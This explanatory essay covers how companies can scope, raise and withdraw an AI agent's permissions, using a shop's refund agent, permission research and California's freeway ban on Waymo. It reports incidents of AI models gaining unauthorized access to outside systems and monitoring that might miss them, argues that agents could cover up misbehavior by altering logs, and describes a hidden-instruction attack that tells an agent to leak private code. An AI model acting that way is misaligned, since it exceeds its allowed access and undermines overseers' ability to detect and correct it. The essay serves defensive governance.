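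Running one request a thousand times measures how consistently the agent handles that request, but shows almost nothing about how it handles others. The old refunds also include any mistakes the staff made, so an agent that copies those mistakes would score well. If the developer trains the next model on similar cases, the shop may see the same misleading improvement that Kutasov and colleagues found, though keeping some cases private would help.

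Companies can also log everything an agent does, which lets them examine its past work more thoroughly than any employer could examine its staff's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which the company carried out after discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already known and no others of similar or greater severity.

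However, an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that turned out to involve internet access, including an incident from January. Even when a log is complete, reviewers may not look in the right part of it, or may find it hard to interpret. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in one incident, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions seem justified.

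The logs need protection too. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that companies should treat the systems that record agents' behavior as critical to security, although recent incidents left plenty of evidence and current models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do. The shop could start by denying its refund agent permission to change the log of its actions. Quick detection is not enough either. In an OpenAI incident that Rein cites, monitoring flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

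Finally, authority is easier to take back from an agent than from an employee, who may resent a demotion or leave. The shop can restore the $50 limit in seconds, or return to the previous model if the developer still offers it. Neither step recovers money already paid out, but because an increase is easy to reverse, the shop has good reason to accept a shorter record for a temporary increase than for a permanent one. If the payment service also stops issuing refunds once they total $2,000 until someone reviews them, raising the limit to $500 too early could cost the shop at most $2,000 in wrong payments before that review.

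## Setting and changing an agent's permissions

A temporary rise in the refund limit is easy to reverse only if the shop knows exactly what it changed, and has decided beforehand what would make it change its mind. A table with a row for each task is enough to keep track of both. To fill in a row, the manager:

1. names the task and the person who answers for the result
2. lists the smallest set of data and systems the task needs
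3. writes down the choices the agent will make, including the choice to refuse
4. works out what a mistake could cost before anyone noticed, and uses that to decide who must agree and how much the agent may do between reviews
5. compares the row with the existing ones, in case their permissions are dangerous together

Here is how the table might look for the refund agent after it has also taken on delivery complaints:

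| Task | Resources | Choices left to the agent | Who must agree | Limits on rate and total | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay a kitchen refund of up to $50 | the account and order of the customer who wrote in; the refund function | whether the claim meets the policy, and the amount | nobody | one refund per item; $2,000 between reviews | customer service manager |
| Pay a kitchen refund above $50 | the same | what to propose | a member of staff | 30 requests an hour, as many as one reviewer can read properly | customer service manager |
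| Refuse a kitchen refund | the account and order only | whether to refuse, and how to explain it | nobody up to $50; staff above that | 50 refusals between reviews | customer service manager |
| Answer a delivery complaint | the status of one order | the wording of the reply | nobody for information; staff for compensation | 100 replies an hour | delivery manager |

Kitchen refunds are one kind of task but take up three rows, because the agent has different authority over each outcome. Refusals need their own row because a payment limit doesn't restrict them. The agent isn't allowed to do any task that has no row, such as renewing a subscription or issuing a gift voucher.

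The shop should also note which system enforces each entry. The payment service can hold a $300 refund, and the order system can open only one customer's account. The column of choices is worth filling in even though no system can fully enforce it. If someone replaces the refund policy with a vaguer goal, that column has to change, and the manager will see that the agent has gained authority even though every limit is the same.

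### Adding a product line

Suppose the shop starts selling clothes and expects 60 refund requests a day for them. The manager has to ask whether the agent knows the rules for clothes, what new information it needs, and whether staff have time for the extra reviews. The agent will probably need access to the warehouse's notes on returned items, which record whether the clothes have been worn. This access seems harmless compared with the permissions the agent already has.

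Having staff approve every clothing refund at first would be safer than copying the kitchen rows with their $50 limit. Copying them would still count as a horizontal change, but the agent would be paying clothing refunds on the first morning before anyone had checked its work on clothes. The shop can add the $50 limit later as a separate vertical change. At two minutes each, 60 reviews take two hours a day, and after five days staff will have checked 300 proposals. If the shop can't spare two hours a day, it can send the agent 30 of the 60 requests and have staff handle the others as before.

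The manager should decide in advance what would end the experiment. It might end if staff are still correcting more than, say, one clothing proposal in 20 after the first week, or if kitchen refunds get worse, whether because the longer instructions confuse the agent or because the reviewers are rushing. The shop can then delete the clothing row and keep the kitchen rows. If nearly all the corrections concern clothes that "do not fit as expected", it can withdraw the agent's permission for only those claims.

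### Paying refunds of up to $500 without review

Raising the limit on kitchen refunds to $500 requires no new data, and the manager already has a fair idea of how well the agent handles refunds of this size because it has been proposing them. But staff will no longer stop its mistakes, so the manager has to consider how many there will be, how late the shop will notice them, whether it can recover the money, and whether the higher limit will attract thieves.

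The limit on a single refund also affects how quickly the agent reaches the limit on total unreviewed payments. Suppose that each day the agent handles 200 refunds of up to $50, averaging $20, and 40 between $50 and $500, averaging $150. Whenever it reaches the total limit, it stops until someone has spent 20 minutes checking a sample.

| | $50 limit, $2,000 total | $500 limit, $2,000 total | $500 limit, $5,000 total |
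| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid without approval each day | $4,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Stops each day | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Staff time at the stops | 40 min | 100 min | 40 min |
| Staff time approving refunds | 80 min | 0 | 0 |
| Most it can pay wrongly before a stop | $2,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |

If the shop raises the limit but keeps the total the same, it saves only 20 minutes a day, because the agent stops more often. To save the full 80 minutes, it has to accept a possible loss of $5,000 instead of $2,000. A manager who thought only about the $500 would miss the decision about whether to accept that larger loss, which is more important.

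For the first few weeks, staff should probably check all 40 of the larger refunds the next day. This saves no time, but customers get their money sooner and the shop finds out how often the agent is wrong. If a review costs $1 and a wrong refund costs $150, reviewing refunds beforehand saves money once more than one in 150 is wrong, assuming that reviewers catch every mistake. At a rate of exactly one in 150, 200 refunds in a five-day week would contain one or two mistakes on average, and three or more in about one week in seven. Three mistakes in a week are therefore only weak evidence of a higher rate, but they are reason enough to restore the $50 limit, since that takes only 80 minutes a day. A cluster of claims just below $500 or a new model behind the agent would also be a reason to restore it.

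The two changes need different evidence. For clothes, the shop needs to know how well the agent handles cases it hasn't seen before. For the higher limit, it needs to know what uncaught mistakes cost on cases the agent sees every day.

### Permissions computed for each task

A fixed table gives the agent the same access whichever task it is doing. Employers mostly treat people this way too. A new clerk receives a customer service login in the first week and keeps it, even on days when the work doesn't require all the access it provides. Noyan (2026) says in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that resetting a person's access for every task would take up too much of other people's time. But fixed access leaves many permissions unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which accounts used only 1% of their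 permissions.

An agent's task usually arrives as text, and a program can read it and set the permissions in less than a second. In this respect the comparison with employees understates what a company can do. Noyan's design grants a permission only if it passes each of these checks:

- a role ceiling, a fixed list of what agents in a given department may ever have
- a classifier, a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs
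- a set of prohibitions, which remove a permission if it would form a dangerous pair with another

Noyan tested this on an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or e-mailing someone outside the company. The classifier learned from 500 labelled tasks, and Noyan held back another 100 for the test. Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four have the highest weight, eight the middle one and three the lowest, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure score of

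4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

Exposure here counts permissions that someone could misuse, not the harm an error does before it stops. The role ceiling reduced exposure by 8.65 points on average, or 27.9%. Together, the ceiling and the classifier reduced it by 26.15 points, or 84.4%. Of the 4.85 points left, only about 0.5 came from permissions the task didn't need.

The comparison with an agent that holds all 15 permissions makes the classifier look better than it should, since few companies would give an agent all of them. But the classifier also removed 78% of what remained after the role ceiling, and a role ceiling is roughly what companies use now.

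More seriously, as Noyan acknowledges, the score also improves when permissions that the task needed are removed. The classifier withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks, and the role ceiling raised this to 23%. Those tasks would fail or send someone a request for more access. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that practical use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to be missing a needed permission and a precision of at least 0.90, which means that roughly nine in ten granted permissions are needed. No version met both conditions. The most precise one reached 0.94 but left 27% of tasks without a needed permission. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, as the classifier reduced this to 11%, but it granted something unnecessary in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings.

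Noyan argues that a better classifier wouldn't help much because the permissions are too coarse. Permission to read "the database" covers both harmless and confidential records, and that permission accounted for about a third of the remaining risk. If that is right, the shop would gain more from having separate permissions for reading one customer's order and reading the whole order database than from a better classifier.

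The prohibitions made no difference while the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier, the prohibitions cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5–13.6% but blocked 6–31% of those departments' ordinary tasks. Nearly every blocked task needed only one permission of the forbidden pair, which the rule removed because the role ceiling also included the other. Noyan suggests enforcing such rules when the agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

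All of the test tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how the classifier would cope with an attacker. If a shop used the customer's message as the task description, a dishonest customer could write the text that determines the agent's permissions. The shop's own software should first sort the request into a category and give the classifier only that category. But with so few kinds of task, the shop could look up the category in its table and do without the classifier. Noyan's method is more useful for a general office assistant that gets hundreds of differently worded requests.

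### Permissions that change while the agent works

Computing permissions from the task description works only if the description shows what the task will need. An agent repairing a failing program doesn't know which files it will have to change until it has looked. Parkinson and colleagues propose permissions that an agent borrows and returns, which suit this kind of work better. The owner limits what the agent may borrow on top of its baseline permissions. A further limit, which borrowing can never exceed, forbids certain combinations, such as all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

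Borrowing uses up a budget minute by minute. In simplified form, the cost per minute is

*s* × (sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions), where *s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9, and *φ* is the share of the nearest forbidden combination that the agent has already collected. The value of *s* is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses the third, however much of the budget is left. It also keeps a record of the properties for the whole session, because an agent that has read private data still has it in its context after it gives up access.

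In the main example, a coding agent fixes a program that is open to the public. It has already read comments from strangers, so the charge for borrowing read access is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a second property, and the charge for both together is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent borrows both for 20 minutes at the start, the total is 240 units. If it reads for six minutes, asks for write access only once it knows the fix, and returns everything six minutes later, the total is 93 units, including a small surcharge for asking repeatedly.

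In a second example, hidden instructions tell the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent obtains eight private collections of code before the budget runs out and the system takes them all back. Its attempt to publish fails because it would complete the forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the ceiling, not the budget, stopped the leak. The budget only limited how much the agent could read and for how long.

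These examples come from a short simulation with numbers chosen to show how the model behaves, so they aren't evidence that it works. The largest open question is whether agents would economize at all. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. An agent that ignores the prices would still be limited by the budget, but it might often use it up halfway through a job.

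Borrowing authority also suits some actions better than others. A short loan of write access limits the damage if someone can restore the old files, but a refund or a leak takes seconds, so it can happen during even a short loan. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend either withholding authority whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval each time it is used. The refund agent would also run into the ceiling, because its ordinary work combines all three properties. The shop would have to split the job, for example by letting one session read the customer's message and pass on only an order number and a reason from a fixed list.

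The company can use the log of loans when it reviews its table. If an agent borrows the same permission in most of its recent tasks, the system suggests adding it to the baseline. It also suggests removing permissions that nobody uses. The owner decides in both cases. Parkinson and colleagues stress that frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission, not that letting the agent keep it is safe. Similarly, forty approvals a day are a reason to consider raising the $500 limit, but they don't show that the agent's proposals are right.

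### Passing on only part of an agent's rights

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents. The refund agent might start a helper to match the 200 returned items in the restaurant chain's claim to delivery notes. By default, the helper may get all of the refund agent's permissions, including the right to pay refunds. OpenAI's Codex passes on permissions this way.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the rights its helper needs for its part of the task. Here the helper would get only read access to one restaurant's delivery records. They add that the right to do something shouldn't automatically include the right to let others do it, because an agent may be good at a task but bad at judging which agents to trust with it. If monitoring finds something suspicious, the system should cancel the permissions along the whole chain at once.

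Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, show how an access system could enforce this. An agent may use a resource only if it belongs to all of these sets:

*what the person who delegated the task may use* ∩ *what the current session covers* ∩ *what the delegation covers*

In one example, an employee called Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent's session covers Bob's engineering department. The agent can open a design folder because Bob can and because the folder belongs to engineering. It loses access when the hour ends, or earlier if Bob loses his own access. A delegation can also limit the number of further hand-offs or require several people to agree. The system adds these rules on top of a company's existing ones, so the company doesn't have to write new ones for every agent.

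Narrowing each helper's access doesn't limit how much several helpers can do together, so those that can pay refunds still need a shared limit on the total. It isn't always obvious which of two delegations is narrower. Reading one customer's bank details covers less data than reading every product review, but few people would call it the smaller permission. Ibrahim and Li leave it to each organization to decide which permissions count as narrower.

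Delegation also complicates the last column of the table. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent should answer for all the work it delegates, so it can't excuse itself by blaming its helper. This determines which agent's work to examine, but the customer service manager still answers for kitchen refunds, however many helpers the agent starts.

### Taking Waymo off the freeway

California recently withdrew permission for part of the work done by Waymo's driverless taxis and left the rest alone. The regulator had to decide how much a machine may do and where, as people must when they set an AI agent's permissions, although a car is not an agent in the sense of a model that calls software tools.

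Waymo first offered driverless freeway rides in November 2025, to some of its customers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that, in the same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) widened the area where the cars may operate. Both expansions were horizontal, since they let cars that already drove themselves do so in more places.

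Freeways proved harder for Waymo's driverless cars. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and reported more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, then resumed the rides later that year. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Nobody was hurt. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but its cars kept driving themselves on city streets.

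The DMV could be this selective because of rules it adopted in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists restrictions on location, speed, weather and fleet size among the DMV's new powers. The rules also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the officials' message.

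The order also states what Waymo must do to have it reversed. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the company must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. More miles on city streets would not meet that condition. Waymo's overall record is good, and Potter cites the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but an average over all roads can hide a weakness on one kind of road. The DMV also has reason to ask for more than a promise, because the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrections.

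MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and Potter reports that it is doing so. The state therefore withdrew breadth for passengers, whose taxis no longer take the freeway, and authority for Waymo's engineers, who must again have a person ready to take over during freeway tests. In a table like the shop's, both changes would appear in the freeway row, and the row for city streets would stay the same.

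### Simpler designs

Keeping such a table takes work, and many companies would prefer a single scale. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes Steve Yegge's popular scale for programmers, which runs from using no AI to building one's own system for coordinating agents. A single number is easy to remember and to compare across teams, and a company can attach fixed duties to each level, such as staff training or a monthly audit. If staff would follow a scale but let a table go out of date, the scale is better. In ordinary jobs, breadth and authority tend to grow together, so a single number may often leave out little.

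California also uses a ladder. A company must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to carry the public. For ordinary cars, it must complete 50,000 miles at each of the two testing stages. This makes sense for a new company because the state knows very little about it. But if the ladder had been the DMV's only option, it would have had to choose in November between leaving the cars on the freeway and putting safety drivers back in all of them.

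A ladder can describe only a few arrangements. If each of the four rows in the shop's table can have one of three settings (staff do the work, the agent proposes, or the agent acts alone), there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. If the shop applied a single level to the whole agent, every row would have the same setting, so only three combinations would be left. Most of the other 78 are probably useless, but the shop uses one of them every day, in which the agent acts alone on small refunds and proposes large ones.

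Osmani argues that a single scale mixes up how far one agent may go on its own with how many agents a person can coordinate, and advises moving up one axis at a time. This is close to the case for granting breadth and authority separately, although Osmani's second axis counts agents instead of kinds of task. The same article still combines both axes in one scale, apparently for convenience, with six levels from "assist" to "managed by exception" and coordination appearing only near the top.

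Tiers based on consequence and reversibility are a stronger alternative. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, with a person's approval. Such tiers address harm directly and cover new tasks without anyone adding a row. For example, the rule "Staff approve any payment above $50" applies to pans, clothes and any products the shop adds later. Using tiers can also correct a manager's instincts. Osmani observes that an agent may deserve more autonomy when rewriting a payment system than when automating documentation, if the payment system has strong tests and its changes can be cleanly undone, while nobody has agreed on what the documentation should say.

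Tiers are probably the best starting point for deciding who must approve an action, but they are less useful for deciding which tasks the agent should do. Renewing a $30 subscription would fall into the lowest tier, but it isn't part of the refund agent's job. An agent can also handle one task better than another in the same tier, as the DMV found with roads. A company can deal with both problems by using tiers to fill in the approval column and keeping a separate list of the tasks the agent may do.

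The remaining option is to set no permissions in advance and decide on each action as it comes up. Noyan describes Conseca, a system by Tsai and Bagdasarian, as generating a policy whenever the agent tries to act, and the models that review commands in coding agents work similarly. The argument for this approach is that the reviewer has the most information at that moment, including the exact amount, the recipient and everything the agent has done so far. It doesn't have to predict what a task will need, which Noyan's classifier got wrong in a fifth of cases.

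But by then an attacker may already have influenced the agent, and perhaps the material the reviewer sees. Noyan's classifier makes its decision before the agent has read anything, so a hijacked agent can't influence it to grant more permissions. Without fixed limits, the shop also can't work out how much it could lose in a day, because that depends on thousands of future decisions. Reviewing individual actions is therefore most useful within fixed limits that the reviewer can't override. For example, the reviewer may refuse a $30 refund that looks odd, but it can't approve one that takes the total over $2,000.

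Separate settings for breadth and authority are worth the trouble if the tasks differ enough that the company would give the agent more freedom in one than in another, or might want to withdraw one and keep the others. They are also useful if different people have the evidence about different tasks, as when warehouse staff know about deliveries and customer service staff know about refunds. They only add work if the agent has one task, or if everything it does is easy to undo, as when a coding agent works on a copy that its owner can throw away. They also don't help if the product can't enforce them. For example, a list of permitted tasks gives little protection when the agent has a shell that can run almost any program.

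The shop can check this by filling in the table once and merging the rows that have the same entries. If only one row is left, a single setting is enough. If the table instead grows to 40 rows, whoever maintains it will start copying entries from the row above without thinking. It would then be better to set a default for each tier of consequence and write separate rows only for the exceptions.
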